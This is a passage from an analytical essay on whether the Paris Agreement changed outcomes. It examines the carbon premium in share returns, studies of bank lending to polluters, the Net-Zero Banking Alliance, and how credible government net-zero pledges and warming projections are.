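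The best-known evidence for a lasting change is the carbon premium. In a series of papers from 2021 onwards, Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk found that companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, which they interpret as compensation for transition risk. According to Forino and colleagues' summary of these papers, the premium became large and highly significant only after Paris. If that is right, the Agreement made it more expensive for polluters to raise money, which would matter far more than a brief fall in their share prices.

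Researchers still dispute whether the premium exists. One reason for doubt, noted in *Carbon-Sensitive Fund Construction and Hedging for Green Unit-Linked Life Insurance* (2025), is that the premium follows a company's total emissions and not its carbon intensity (emissions per dollar of revenue). A carbon tax should burden companies in proportion to their intensity. If one company has ten times the sales and ten times the emissions of another, the tax takes the same share of revenue from both. Those who think the premium exists can reply that governments may target the biggest emitters first.

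Total emissions also rise with sales. A cement company that sells 20% more emits roughly 20% more carbon dioxide, and its shares probably rise as investors learn about the extra sales. If a researcher ranks companies by emissions figures that investors did not yet have, companies that had a good year will tend to have both higher rankings and high returns, even if nobody demanded compensation for climate risk. Intensity stays the same in this example, so we would expect this error to produce a premium in totals but not in intensity.

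There is also too little data. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026) warns that carbon premia can be weak in limited samples and can move with other known patterns in share returns. If the gap between polluters' returns and everyone else's varies by 10 points from year to year, its average is still uncertain by about 3 points after ten years. A true premium of 1 point would be too small to detect, and a period of rising oil prices could make a premium appear where none exists.

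In the example above, raising the required return by 1 point lowered the price by 11%. In their event study, Schütze and colleagues found that large emitters' share prices fell by 1.4%, which roughly corresponds to a rise of only about 0.1 points, from 8% to 8.1%. So if a premium of a point or more appeared after Paris, investors must have added nearly all of it later. Prices would have fallen gradually as they did so, lowering polluters' returns in the same years that the premium was supposed to be raising them.

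### What a price move reveals about expectations

Now suppose that investors changed their profit forecasts and left the required return alone. A share price then contains information about how likely they think strict policy is:

fall in price ≈ rise in probability × loss if the policy happens

If strict policy would halve a coal company's value, a 3% fall in its shares implies that investors raised their estimate of the probability of that policy by about 6 percentage points, since 3% / 50% = 6%. The exact figure depends slightly on their starting estimate. If they already put the chance at 20%, the shares were trading at 90% of their no-policy value, and the rise is 5.4 points.

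The size of the loss matters much more, and nobody observes it. The same 3% fall has very different meanings under different assumptions.

| If strict policy happens, the company loses | Rise in probability implied by a 3% fall |
|---|---|
| 80% of its value | 4 points |
| 50% of its value | 6 points |
| 20% of its value | 15 points |
| Half its profits, but only from year 15 | 19 points |

The last row assumes steady profits and a required return of 8%. Under those assumptions, profits after year 15 make up about 32% of the share's value today, so losing half of them lowers that value by 16%. Investors can therefore expect strict policy and still barely mark down a coal company, if they think the policy will come late. Debt has the opposite effect, because in an indebted company like Peabody a small loss in the value of the mines produces a large fall in the share price. The formula should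 therefore use the value of the whole company, including its debt.

*A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (Barnett, 2024) provides some support for reading prices in this way. Barnett found that the shares most exposed to a shift away from fossil fuels fell after events that made the shift more likely, and rose after events that made it less likely. But in his model these shares fall whether investors expect a carbon tax or a breakthrough in clean technology. To separate the two, he looked at oil production and prices. Producers who expect a new technology to replace oil should pump faster while they still can, which lowers the oil price, whereas an expected tax should make them hold back. In the data, production rose and the price fell when a transition became more likely. This suggests that investors and producers were thinking more about technology than about taxes, though the evidence is indirect and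 significant only for 2009 to 2019.

The other big unknown is how much investors expected the agreement, since only unexpected news moves prices. If they already thought a deal in Paris was 80% likely, four-fifths of its effect was in share prices before the conference ended. The 1.4% fall in large emitters' shares would be the remaining fifth, and the full effect would be 7%. If they thought a deal was only 20% likely, the full effect would be less than 2%.

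Antoniuk and Leirvik treat the deal as a surprise, partly because the 2009 Copenhagen conference had failed. Mukanjari and Sterner suspected in 2017 that investors had expected it, and they seem right, given how much of the deal was public beforehand. The 1.5°C aim was probably less expected than the rest of the Agreement, but because it arrived on the same day, no event study could measure its effect separately.

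## Finding out whether banks moved money

Bank lending matters because a company that can't renew its loans may have to cancel projects, while a fall in its share price mostly hurts its shareholders. Some banks lent less to heavy emitters after 2015, but the best evidence links these cuts to individual banks' climate pledges, some made before the Paris conference, rather than to the Agreement itself. The companies that lost credit don't seem to have polluted less as a result.

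### What loan records can separate

Loan records show which bank lent how much to whom, whereas a share price combines everything investors believe about a company. The records help researchers tell whether lending to a polluter fell because the bank wanted to lend less or because the company wanted to borrow less. Many polluters had reason to borrow less in 2015, since oil prices had collapsed and oil companies were cancelling projects.

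Suppose that Bank A promises to lend less to polluters and Bank B doesn't. The loans below are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A to a steel company | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Bank A to a software company | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| Bank B to the same steel company | 100 | 80 | −20 |

Comparing Bank A's two clients gives a difference-in-differences estimate of −40 − 5 = −45. This removes anything that affects all of Bank A's lending, such as a shortage of funds, but the estimate still includes the steel company's lower demand for credit as if it were a climate effect. Comparing the two banks' loans to the steel company gives −40 − (−20) = −20. This removes the change in demand, because the company needs the same amount of money whichever bank it asks.

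The comparison between banks is more convincing, but like the comparisons between countries, it misses any effect of Paris that both groups share. Researchers who control for demand can detect only differences between banks, but if they look for an effect on all banks instead, they may mistake falling demand for that effect.

With thousands of loans, researchers do these subtractions by regression. They give each bank its own constant, which removes lasting differences between banks, and add controls for factors that change over time, such as a bank's bad loans or a borrower's debt and profits. These controls adjust only for what the accounts show. If an oil company quietly shelves a new field, it will ask for less money, but its accounts will look the same for a while.

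### Euro-area banks after Paris

Reghezza, Altunbas and colleagues (2021), in *Do banks fuel climate change?*, compared polluters with cleaner companies that borrowed from the same banks. Their working paper for the European Central Bank (ECB) uses confidential records of large loans, meaning those worth at least €300 million or 10% of the bank's capital. The data cover 185 euro-area banks and 230 companies in the euro area and the United States from 2014 to 2018. In simplified form, the model is:

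loan share = *β* × (polluter × after Paris) + bank, sector and country effects + controls

The loan share is the percentage of a bank's lending that goes to one company, and a polluter is a company that emits more than about 2.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the median in the sample. The estimate of *β* was about −3 percentage points. That looks like a big shift, since the average polluter's share before Paris was 10.8%. (This can hardly be a share of the whole loan book, because EU rules normally stop a bank from lending one client more than a quarter of its capital. It is probably a share of the bank's large loans.)

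The unadjusted averages show a much smaller change. Polluters' average share fell from 10.8% to 10.2% and that of cleaner companies rose by about 0.1 points, a difference of 0.7 points. More than three-quarters of the headline effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustments. The adjustments may be right, but the equation in the paper has no separate terms for being a polluter or for the years after Paris, which this design normally needs. If the researchers also left these terms out of the estimation, *β* partly measures how polluters differ from other companies both before and after Paris.

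Even a correct estimate would overstate how much money moved, because it measures the difference between two shares of the same total. If a bank moves 3 percentage points from polluters to cleaner clients, one share falls by 3 points and the other rises by 3, so the difference changes by 6.

Pressure from bank supervisors, unrelated to the climate, could also plausibly explain the shift. Reghezza and colleagues found that the result came mainly from banks with low profits and many bad loans. Euro-area supervisors were pressing these banks to clean up their balance sheets, and loans to struggling metal and energy companies were obvious ones to cut first. With only two years of data from before Paris, it is hard to tell whether the shift was already under way. An earlier study by Mésonnier, which the paper cites, found that French banks cut credit to fossil-based sectors over 2010–2017, a period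 that starts well before the Agreement.

The paper also tests the effect of Trump's announcement in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement. Afterwards, euro-area banks' loan share to polluters in the United States fell by about 2.4 percentage points relative to other companies. This is strange if banks were worried about strict climate policy, because the announcement made such policy less likely there. Reghezza and colleagues suggest that the announcement increased uncertainty, trade tensions and the risk to banks' reputations. But they also give reasons why banks might have lent more to American polluters, so either a rise or a fall would have been consistent with some explanation of how Paris affected lending. Shareholders barely reacted to the same news.

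### The Colombian figure of 46%

A much larger estimate comes from Colombia, where oil and coal made up most exports in 2014. Bohorquez-Penuela, Noailly and Shehadeh (2024), in *Climate Transition Risks and Bank Lending*, report that the Paris Agreement led to a 46% fall in bank credit to fossil-fuel firms. They used the national credit registry for 2010 to 2019 to compare about 1,600 fossil-fuel firms with 272,000 others.

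The 46% figure is a mistake, because the model measures credit in logarithms. Its coefficient of −0.462 means that credit fell to *e*^−0.462 = 0.63 times what it would otherwise have been, a drop of 37%. Two other versions of the model give a drop of about 30%.

The timing is a bigger problem. The study dates the shock to the third quarter of 2016, nine months after the Paris deal, when Colombia's Congress began to debate ratification. The authors think local bankers only then grasped what the Agreement meant for them, but it seems unlikely that bankers in an oil-exporting country took that long to notice it. When the authors used the date of the deal instead, the model failed the parallel-trends test.

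The collapse in oil prices from mid-2014 explains the pattern better. Bohorquez-Penuela and colleagues estimate that between the second quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, banks had already raised their estimates of the probability that fossil-fuel firms would default by about 4 percentage points relative to other firms. Credit to these firms fell by about 17% over the same period, although that estimate is noisy. The researchers tried to rule out the oil price by moving the start date to 2014 and 2015, and found that credit fell only several quarters later. But a delay is to be expected, because companies can rely on cash and existing loans for a while.

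The evidence for an effect of climate policy is stronger for coal. Most of the fall in credit to Colombian coal firms came from 2018 onwards, after the country's coal exports had peaked. Nearly 80% of those exports went to Europe, where power companies were burning less coal. If European climate policy reduced those sales, it also reduced lending in Colombia, but the banks would have been responding to the coal firms' lost sales rather than to the Paris goal itself.

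### What polluters pay for loans

Banks can also keep lending to polluters but charge them more. Several studies found that banks did so after Paris, but the increases seem small. According to Bohorquez-Penuela and colleagues, Delis and colleagues found that banks charged fossil-fuel firms a "very small" premium, and only after 2015. Ehlers, Packer and de Greiff (2022) looked at syndicated loans, which several banks share, and found that the premium also applied to heavy emitters in other industries. Banks with a green reputation tended to refuse these companies altogether rather than charge them more than other banks did. In Colombia, interest rates on new loans to fossil-fuel firms did not rise relative to those for other firms.

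A premium that appears only after 2015 may be a response to the Paris goal, but oil companies had also become riskier borrowers by then. A small premium would also do little to reduce emissions. On a loan of €100 million, an extra 0.1 percentage points costs €100,000 a year, which is unlikely to decide whether a company closes a coal plant.

### Banks that made pledges

*Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024, revised August 2026) provides the strongest evidence that banks chose to lend less to polluters. It covers 27 banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a scheme in which companies commit to setting emissions targets in line with climate science. Most of the banks named in the paper are European, including ING, BNP Paribas and HSBC.

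The study covers 2,216 companies from 2013 to 2018. Companies might choose their banks because of the pledges, so Kacperczyk and Peydró counted a company as exposed only if it had borrowed from one of these banks between 2000 and 2012. They tested whether exposed companies with high emissions lost credit after their banks made pledges. The results below compare companies one standard deviation apart in log emissions, so one emits roughly 15 times as much as the other.

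| Outcome for the higher emitter | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Debt to banks | −10.4% |
| Debt to other lenders | No clear change |
| Total debt | −5.5% |
| Investment | −4% |
| Total assets | −2% |
| Interest costs | +2% |

In a separate test, they compared banks with and without pledges that could lend to the same company in the same quarter, like the two lenders to the steel company. In a typical quarter, a given bank had about a 12% chance of joining a loan to a given company. For the higher emitter, a pledge lowered that chance to between 10% and 11%. Banks that joined lent about as much as before. Since this test holds the company's demand for credit constant, it is good evidence that the banks changed their behaviour.

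The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because more than 80% of the companies had borrowed from a bank that later made a pledge, which leaves a small comparison group. The fall in total debt also stops being statistically significant when the model compares only companies in the same narrow industry, though its size hardly changes.

More importantly here, it is unclear whether Paris had anything to do with the pledges. The first banks joined SBTi in June 2015, six months before the deal. The model also controls for any general change among heavy emitters after mid-2015, specifically to remove the effects of shocks such as Paris. Among companies with no ties to the pledging banks, heavy emitters' bank debt showed no clear change up to mid-2016. This is probably the nearest thing to a test of whether Paris changed lending everywhere, but it covers few companies and only the first six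 months after the deal.

The temperature goal may still have shaped what the pledges came to mean. SBTi had no formal method for judging banks' loans until 2022, so banks had to decide for themselves what they had promised, and a goal that was already well known was useful for that. In September 2018, for example, ING announced that it would steer its €500 billion loan book towards the two-degree goal.

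### Other lenders and borrowers' emissions

If one bank refuses to lend to a polluter and another lends instead, the first bank's pledge changes only its own portfolio. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that other banks only partly replaced the lost loans. Their figure for bank debt includes loans from every bank, so the 10.4% fall already accounts for companies turning to other banks. Bonds and other borrowing did not make up the difference either, so the companies ended up with less money.

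The same study found no sign that this made the heavy emitters cleaner. Over the next three years, they did not cut their emissions relative to cleaner companies, and they were no more likely to set climate targets or use renewable energy. Their environmental ratings did rise by about 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, but Kacperczyk and Peydró suspect greenwashing. Most of the increase came from better scores for awareness of opportunities in clean technology.

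The finding on emissions is less clear than it sounds. Emissions at the average company with ties to a pledging bank fell by 29% relative to companies without such ties. Kacperczyk and Peydró discount this fall because tighter credit should have led heavy emitters to cut by a larger percentage than light ones, and it did not. That seems reasonable, and a few refused loans are unlikely to have caused so large a fall. But their test could easily miss a small effect. If a company's assets shrink by 2%, its emissions might fall by 2% too, and few emissions records are accurate enough to show it.

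There are good reasons to expect little effect on emissions. A steelmaker needs money to replace a coal-fired furnace, so refusing it credit can delay the change. The steelmaker can also raise cash by selling a dirty plant, which the new owner will probably keep running. The shift in lending also favored companies that already had low emissions. Bank debt at the cleanest fifth of companies rose by 44% relative to the dirtiest fifth, but a software company, for example, has few emissions of its own to cut with a larger loan.

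### Nearly $9 trillion for fossil fuels

Campaigners often answer claims of progress by citing the total that banks have provided to fossil-fuel companies. Kacperczyk and Peydró themselves quote a total of $7.9 trillion from 65 big banks between 2015 and 2024, taken from an annual report by a coalition that includes Rainforest Action Network and the Sierra Club. The newest edition, Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), gives a total of $8.7 trillion since 2016, including $906 billion in 2025, nearly 8% more than in 2024.

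These totals are compatible with the lending studies. A bank can lend less to polluters than it otherwise would while total finance for fossil fuels grows, and 27 banks can pull back while others expand. The totals also include much business that the studies leave out. According to Banking on Climate Chaos' *Research Methodology FAQ* (2026), about 41% of the finance in its wider dataset is bonds, which banks mostly sell on to investors. The totals include the full size of a credit line even if the company never draws on it, and include it again at each renewal. They therefore measure banks' willingness to deal with fossil-fuel companies rather than the money that went into wells and mines.

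The coalition's figures are also a poor guide to trends. It revises them every year as it finds new companies and changes the list of banks. It first put the total for 2024 at $869 billion, as Argus Media (2025) reported, but the new edition implies about $842 billion. The coalition also doesn't adjust for inflation. The $906 billion for 2025 is slightly above the ten-year average of $870 billion, but American consumer prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025. In constant dollars, finance in 2025 was probably about a tenth below the average for the decade. That is far from a phase-out, but it doesn't support the coalition's claim that finance "continues to rise" either.

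### The central banks' declaration of 2018

Banks may respond more to their supervisors than to diplomatic agreements. In October 2018 the Network for Greening the Financial System, which eight central banks and supervisors had founded the year before, declared that climate risks are financial risks. In *Who Bears the Transition Risk?*, Schoenauer and Kuntz tested the declaration's effect in Germany, using loans of more than €1 million from about 740 banks between 2016 and 2022.

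The main measure was risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. After the declaration, risk weights for companies in carbon-intensive sectors rose by 2.77 percentage points relative to other companies. With that increase, a bank needs about €0.29 more capital for a €100 loan. If shareholders expect a 10% return on that capital, the loan costs the bank only €0.03 more a year.

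Only private banks raised their risk weights, and they expanded their credit to carbon-intensive companies, as did savings and cooperative banks. The private banks also judged companies by sector, so a cattle farm and an apple farm got the same treatment. The estimate covers the period up to the end of 2022, which includes a pandemic that grounded airlines and an energy crisis that hit heavy industry, so the declaration may not have caused even the small rise in risk weights.

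The study's data begin in 2016, too late for a direct comparison between the declaration and Paris. But the declaration can't explain the earlier shifts in lending, because the share of euro-area banks' loans going to polluters was falling from 2016, and the banks in SBTi were already cutting back by then. The declaration seems to have changed how some German banks calculate risk without reducing their lending to polluters.

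### After the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In 2021 banks turned their separate pledges into a joint one through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which UNEP's finance arm hosted. The alliance asked its members to align their lending and investment with the 1.5°C goal. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Banks began leaving the UN-backed net-zero banking alliance in late 2024, after Trump won the US election. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The alliance relaxed its membership rules in 2025 but kept losing banks. On 3 October 2025 the remaining members voted to close it, leaving only its guidance for banks to use if they wish.

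Several banks weakened their targets around the same time. Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net zero emissions from the companies it finances, and Royal Bank of Canada withdrew its 2030 targets, according to DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surged to $906 Billion in 2025* (2026). RRI's *Banking on Climate Chaos 2026* (2026), a summary of the coalition's report, says that 12 of 15 large North American banks no longer put any meaningful limit on oil and gas lending. But Citi told DeSmog that it still aims for net zero by 2050, and Singapore's banks are keeping their plans, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025).

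The figures for the four biggest American financiers, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, don't fit the idea that the alliance's collapse caused the growth in fossil-fuel finance in 2025. This table adds up the four banks' totals from Banking on Climate Chaos.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel finance, four banks | $191bn | $151bn | $136bn | $180bn | $193bn |
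| Change from the year before | | −21% | −10% | +32% | +7% |

Their finance grew by 32% in 2024, when all four were members for most or all of the year, and by only 7% in 2025, after they had left. Interest rates and the number of big energy deals probably affected these totals more than membership did. Kacperczyk and Peydró cite a 2026 study by Sastry and colleagues that found limited evidence that joining the alliance changed banks' lending. They suspect that early pledges meant more because few banks made them. Explicit policies to stop financing coal are harder to reinterpret than a promise to reach net zero by 2050, and another study they cite, by Green and Vallée, found that banks with such policies did lend less to coal companies.

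The retreat is also uneven. Of the 65 banks, 26 reduced their fossil-fuel finance in 2025, with BNP Paribas cutting its by 28%, while fossil-fuel finance from American banks grew. Banks now also have a commercial reason to do green deals. According to Bloomberg's *Banks Notch Higher Fees From Green Bonds Than Fossil Fuel Debt* (2026), big banks earned about $3.7 billion from climate-related loans and bonds in 2025 and $2.9 billion from fossil fuels. In 2020, they had earned almost twice as much from fossil fuels as from green deals.

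The broken pledges could eventually provide a better test than the original ones. If the targets were limiting banks' lending, banks that dropped them should now be more willing to lend to a given oil company than banks that kept them. Once a few more years of loans are on record, researchers can check this by again comparing two banks' lending to the same borrower.

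## Judging the net-zero pledges made after 2018

Most governments adopted a 2050 net-zero date in some form between 2019 and 2021, and banks used the same date in their own pledges. The date can be traced step by step to the 1.5°C aim, so these pledges are probably the best evidence that the Paris temperature goal itself changed something. But they are mostly evidence of what governments promise, and it is much less clear that the pledges changed policy.

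### How 1.5°C became 2050

At the Paris conference, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The report, published in October 2018, found that in pathways with no or limited overshoot, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. In *Reframing the climate debate* (2022), Van Coppenolle, Blondeel and Van de Graaf point out that delegates from 195 governments approved the summary line by line, so all of them had formally accepted the date. Later in 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at the UN talks.

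A limit on warming implies a carbon budget, and staying within any budget requires net emissions to reach zero eventually (Rogelj, 2023). A rough calculation gives the year by which this must happen.

1. In 2018 the world had warmed by about 1°C, which left 0.5°C. Suppose that methane and other gases use up 0.15°C of that, leaving 0.35°C for carbon dioxide.
2. Each 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.1°C, so the remaining budget is 700 billion tonnes.
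3. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years, they add up to 40 × *T* / 2, or 20*T*. Setting 20*T* equal to 700 gives *T* = 35, and net zero in 2053.

The same steps give very different dates for looser limits.

| Limit | Carbon budget from 2018 | Net zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 700 billion tonnes | 2053 |
| 1.75°C | 1,200 billion tonnes | 2078 |
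| 2°C | 1,700 billion tonnes | 2103 |

Every extra 0.1°C of allowed warming delays the net-zero date by ten years. In 2014, when governments' official limit was 2°C, the IPCC put near-zero emissions at the end of the century, close to the result of this calculation. So if the treaty had contained only the 2°C limit, governments might still have picked a date, but they would have had a scientific reason to pick a later one.

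The idea of a mid-century date is older than the 2018 report, though. Farhana Yamin, a climate negotiator, began promoting net zero in 2013 because she thought the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C was too vague for politicians and the public. Drafts of the Paris Agreement used the phrase, and by 2015 a group of business leaders was calling for net zero by 2050. The IPCC added official backing for that date in 2018.

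The net-zero deadline also depends on when the cuts start. Each year that emissions stay flat brings it forward by one year. Emissions have been roughly flat since 2018, so the same calculation done in 2026 gives 2045. The usual target is still 2050, and governments that keep it are in effect accepting more warming than that date originally implied.

### Who pledged, and when

The table combines the counts by Van Coppenolle and colleagues with later ones from the Net Zero Tracker, a database run by four research groups. The later counts come from *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) and *Factcheck* (Dunne, 2026). All of them include targets that governments have only proposed.

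| Date | Countries | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 24 | – |
| December 2019 | At least 73 | – |
| December 2020 | 127 | 63% |
| End of 2021 | Almost 150 | 89% (carbon dioxide only) |
| May 2022 | 146 | – |
| 2024 | – | 87% |
| September 2025 | 137 | 74% |
| May 2026 | 140 | 74% |

The number of countries with net-zero pledges jumped before the share of global emissions those pledges covered. At a UN summit in September 2019, 66 governments joined the Climate Ambition Alliance, whose members aim for net zero by 2050. The biggest emitters made their pledges later, starting with China in September 2020. In Straub and colleagues' timeline, pledges covered 16% of the world economy at first, then 68%, then 91%.

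For years the Tracker listed countries as having a proposed target largely because they had joined that alliance. In 2025 it began to check whether they had followed up, which probably explains part of the drop that year. Straub and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the United States abandoning its target. But the share of the world's population covered also fell by 9 percentage points, and Americans make up only about 4%, so other countries must account for the rest.

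Corporate pledges followed a similar trend. Of nearly 2,000 large listed companies, 417 had a net-zero target in December 2020 and 1,245 had one in September 2025. The number of American companies with targets grew from 279 to 304 in the last year of that period, even as the US government dropped its own.

### What drove the wave

The timing of the pledges fits well with the IPCC report having prompted them. Only two countries joined the list in 2018, and about 50 joined in 2019. The European Commission proposed net zero by 2050 within two months of the report, and the UK made it law in June 2019.

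But school strikes for the climate spread over the same months, and the strikers often quoted the report, so it's hard to separate the effects of the strikes from those of the report. Protest may help explain why European governments made pledges early, but it can hardly explain China's pledge.

The UN calendar seems to matter more. *The net zero wave*, a study of countries and large listed companies from 2015 to 2023, found that both set their targets in step with the negotiations under the Paris Agreement. India is good evidence that summits can also change what governments decide, not only when they announce it. It had repeatedly refused to set a net-zero target, arguing that rich countries should cut first. At the Glasgow summit in November 2021, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced one for 2070, conditional on $1 trillion in climate finance from developed countries. Saudi Arabia, Russia,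 Australia and the United Arab Emirates also adopted targets in the second half of that year.

Governments may also have copied each other. Japan and South Korea made their pledges soon after China's. *The Power of Peers* (Van Coppenolle, 2025) found that countries' climate ambition converges with that of countries in the same region or with similar levels of democracy or geopolitical ties. Imitation could explain this, but neighbours also share trading partners and energy sources and have voters with similar views, so they could converge without imitating each other. The evidence for companies is more direct. According to the University of Birmingham's *Net zero pledges*, many large corporations made pledges because they felt they had to conform or risk their reputations.

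Falling technology costs are a weak explanation for the timing of the pledges, because solar panels had been getting cheaper for years before 2019. *The net zero wave* provides a better test and found no significant difference between industries in when companies set targets. If cheap technology had been the main driver, electricity companies should have pledged well before cement makers and airlines, which still have few affordable alternatives. Cheaper solar power probably made governments more comfortable with promising net zero, but something else led so many of them to do so in the same three years.

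Of all these causes, the summits and the IPCC report depended most on the Paris Agreement. The summits are evidence that the treaty as a whole influenced the pledges. The case that the temperature goal itself influenced them rests on the choice of 2050 as the target year, and it is weaker for the large emitters that chose other years, such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia (2060) and India (2070).

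### How to grade a pledge

A government has to do very little when it first promises to meet a target for 2050. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a country is likely to deliver: whether the target is legally binding, whether it comes with a credible plan, and whether existing policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade.

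The European Union passed all three tests. It had a binding law and a plan, and its projected emissions for 2030 were lower than in 2020. It would probably still pass, although Straub and colleagues describe how it has since added "flexibilities" to its proposed 2040 target and weakened or delayed rules that hold companies to account.

Brazil's first net-zero pledge failed on every count. In 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro pledged to reach net zero by 2050 if other countries sent money. He had no binding policy or plan to achieve it, and his government weakened the country's NDC.

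Passing one test is not enough for a good grade. Australia had put its target into law by 2023, but Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) lists it among the study's laggards, alongside India, Indonesia and South Africa. The third test counts against India, even though its emissions could rise this decade and still reach zero by 2070. A low grade therefore reflects how little evidence of delivery there is so far, and is a poor guide to whether a government is sincere.

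Rogelj and colleagues graded 35 net-zero targets, and about 90% got one of the two lower grades, according to Axios' *The climate confidence gap* (2023). They then estimated future warming under different assumptions about which promises will be kept.

| Targets that countries meet | Median warming |
|---|---|
| None, only current policies | 2.6°C |
| Net-zero targets with higher confidence | 2.4°C |
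| Also those with lower confidence | 2.0°C |
| Also those with much lower confidence | 1.9°C |
| All of these and all NDCs | 1.7°C (at the peak) |

The largest drop, from 2.4°C to 2.0°C, comes from the middle group, which included China and the United States. The combined effect of the world's pledges therefore depended heavily on these two governments, and the United States has since withdrawn its target.

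Readers who only partly believe the pledges can assign odds to each group of targets. Suppose, using invented odds, that the higher-confidence targets have a 90% chance of success, the middle group 40% and the weakest 10%. Expected warming is then 2.6 − (0.9 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.4) − (0.1 × 0.1) = 2.25°C, roughly halfway between current policies and full delivery.

Later evidence shows slow improvement in the paperwork. In May 2022, by Van Coppenolle and colleagues' count, 35 of 146 countries had put their target into law and 44 had it in a policy document, a combined 54%. Four years later Dunne reported 34 in law and 63 in policy documents out of 140, or 69%. So almost all of the gain came from policy documents, which a new government can replace easily. (The counts are not strictly comparable. ECIU's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2025) has 32 countries with a target in law, or 47 if each EU member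 bound by the European law counts separately.)

Evidence on delivery is less encouraging. Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*, a summary of UNEP's findings, reported that seven members of the G20 group of large economies were on track for their 2030 targets, but few were on a clear path to net zero. Carbon Pulse's *G20 emissions progress paints "sobering picture" for 2030 targets* (June 2026) reported that several major economies would have to more than double their recent pace of cuts to meet their 2030 targets. Among companies with a net-zero target, Straub and colleagues found that only 7% met basic standards, such as having a plan and interim goals.

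### What the pledges are worth in degrees

The Climate Action Tracker updated its estimates in November 2026. Each row of the table adds a set of promises to those in the row above.

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Keep current policies | 2.7°C | 2.2–3.4°C |
| Also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.1–3.2°C |
| Also meet long-term targets that are submitted and binding | 2.1°C | 1.7–2.6°C |
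| Also meet all other announced targets | 1.9°C | 1.5–2.4°C |

Governments' promises lower projected warming by 0.8°C, but 0.7°C of that comes from long-term targets. That part depends on what governments do after 2035, when few of the leaders who made the promises will still be in office. If governments kept every near-term promise but missed the long-term targets, the world would still be heading for 2.6°C of warming.

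The 1.9°C figure may also be slightly too low, because the tracker's 2025 edition still counted the American targets in this scenario, which the United States was abandoning. Leaving those targets out adds 0.06–0.07°C.

UNEP's projection of warming if countries fully deliver their NDCs fell from 3–3.5°C in 2015 to 2.3–2.5°C in 2025, according to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*. UNEP warns that its methods changed in between. Because the projections assume full delivery, the fall is good evidence that governments now promise more than they did, but not that they are keeping their promises.

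### The 2035 targets and the American exit

The third round of NDCs, with targets for 2035, was the first chance to see whether long-term pledges would lead governments to set more ambitious near-term ones. Most governments missed the deadline again, but 163 parties had filed by 9 November 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the talks in Antalya.

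The plans were weak. The tracker's projection of warming under near-term targets was 2.6°C both before and after the round. The UN's summary of the plans found that they would put global emissions in 2035 just 6% below their 2019 level, while a 1.5°C path needs a cut of about 60% (AFP, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, Hürriyet Daily News). UNEP's estimated cut of 11–15% is larger partly because it uses 2025 as the baseline, when emissions were higher.

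These targets are also hard to reconcile with the governments' own net-zero dates. Suppose that every country with a net-zero target cut its emissions in a straight line from 2025 to zero in 2060, ten years later than most have promised, and that all other countries' emissions stayed the same. By 2035 the pledging countries would have cut their emissions by 10/35, or 29%. They produce 74% of the world's emissions, so the global total would fall by about 21%. Meeting their current targets would achieve little more than half to two-thirds of that. Countries don't have to follow a straight line, but a slow start would leave steeper cuts to later governments.

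Some of the weakness comes from the United States, whose second exit from the Agreement also cancelled its NDC and net-zero target. The tracker estimates that this raises projected warming by 0.06–0.07°C if all other countries keep their promises, which is equivalent to about 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or just over three years of the world's emissions. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that UNEP's projection for the NDCs also rose, from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C. Changes in method may have contributed to that rise.

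Those figures measure only the loss of American promises. If the temperature goal works as a focal point, the exit should also have discouraged other countries, and the evidence that it did is mixed. No other G20 member has dropped its net-zero target, and Dunne notes that the United States and Iran are the only two of the world's 20 largest emitters without one. But the tracker reports that Canada and New Zealand are rolling back climate policy, and the 2035 targets are about as weak as one would expect if governments had lost confidence in each other. Still, the exit can't be the main reason for the lack of progress, because current-policy projections stopped improving in 2021, the year the United States rejoined.

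### Did governments that pledged go on to do more?

By the end of 2021, pledges covered nearly 90% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, yet the current-policy projection has not improved since. Governments might have retreated further without their pledges, but it is hard to find a good comparison group to test this. The 50 or so countries without a target are mostly poor and emit little, and the United States is unusual in too many other ways.

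Comparing early and late pledgers has a different problem, which is that governments that already cared about the climate may have been the first to pledge. If Britain and Sweden now have stronger policies than Russia, that alone could be the reason. *The net zero wave* found that countries that pledged early tended to have more robust targets from the beginning, and that late ones may have been making symbolic gestures. No study so far seems to have dealt with this problem convincingly.

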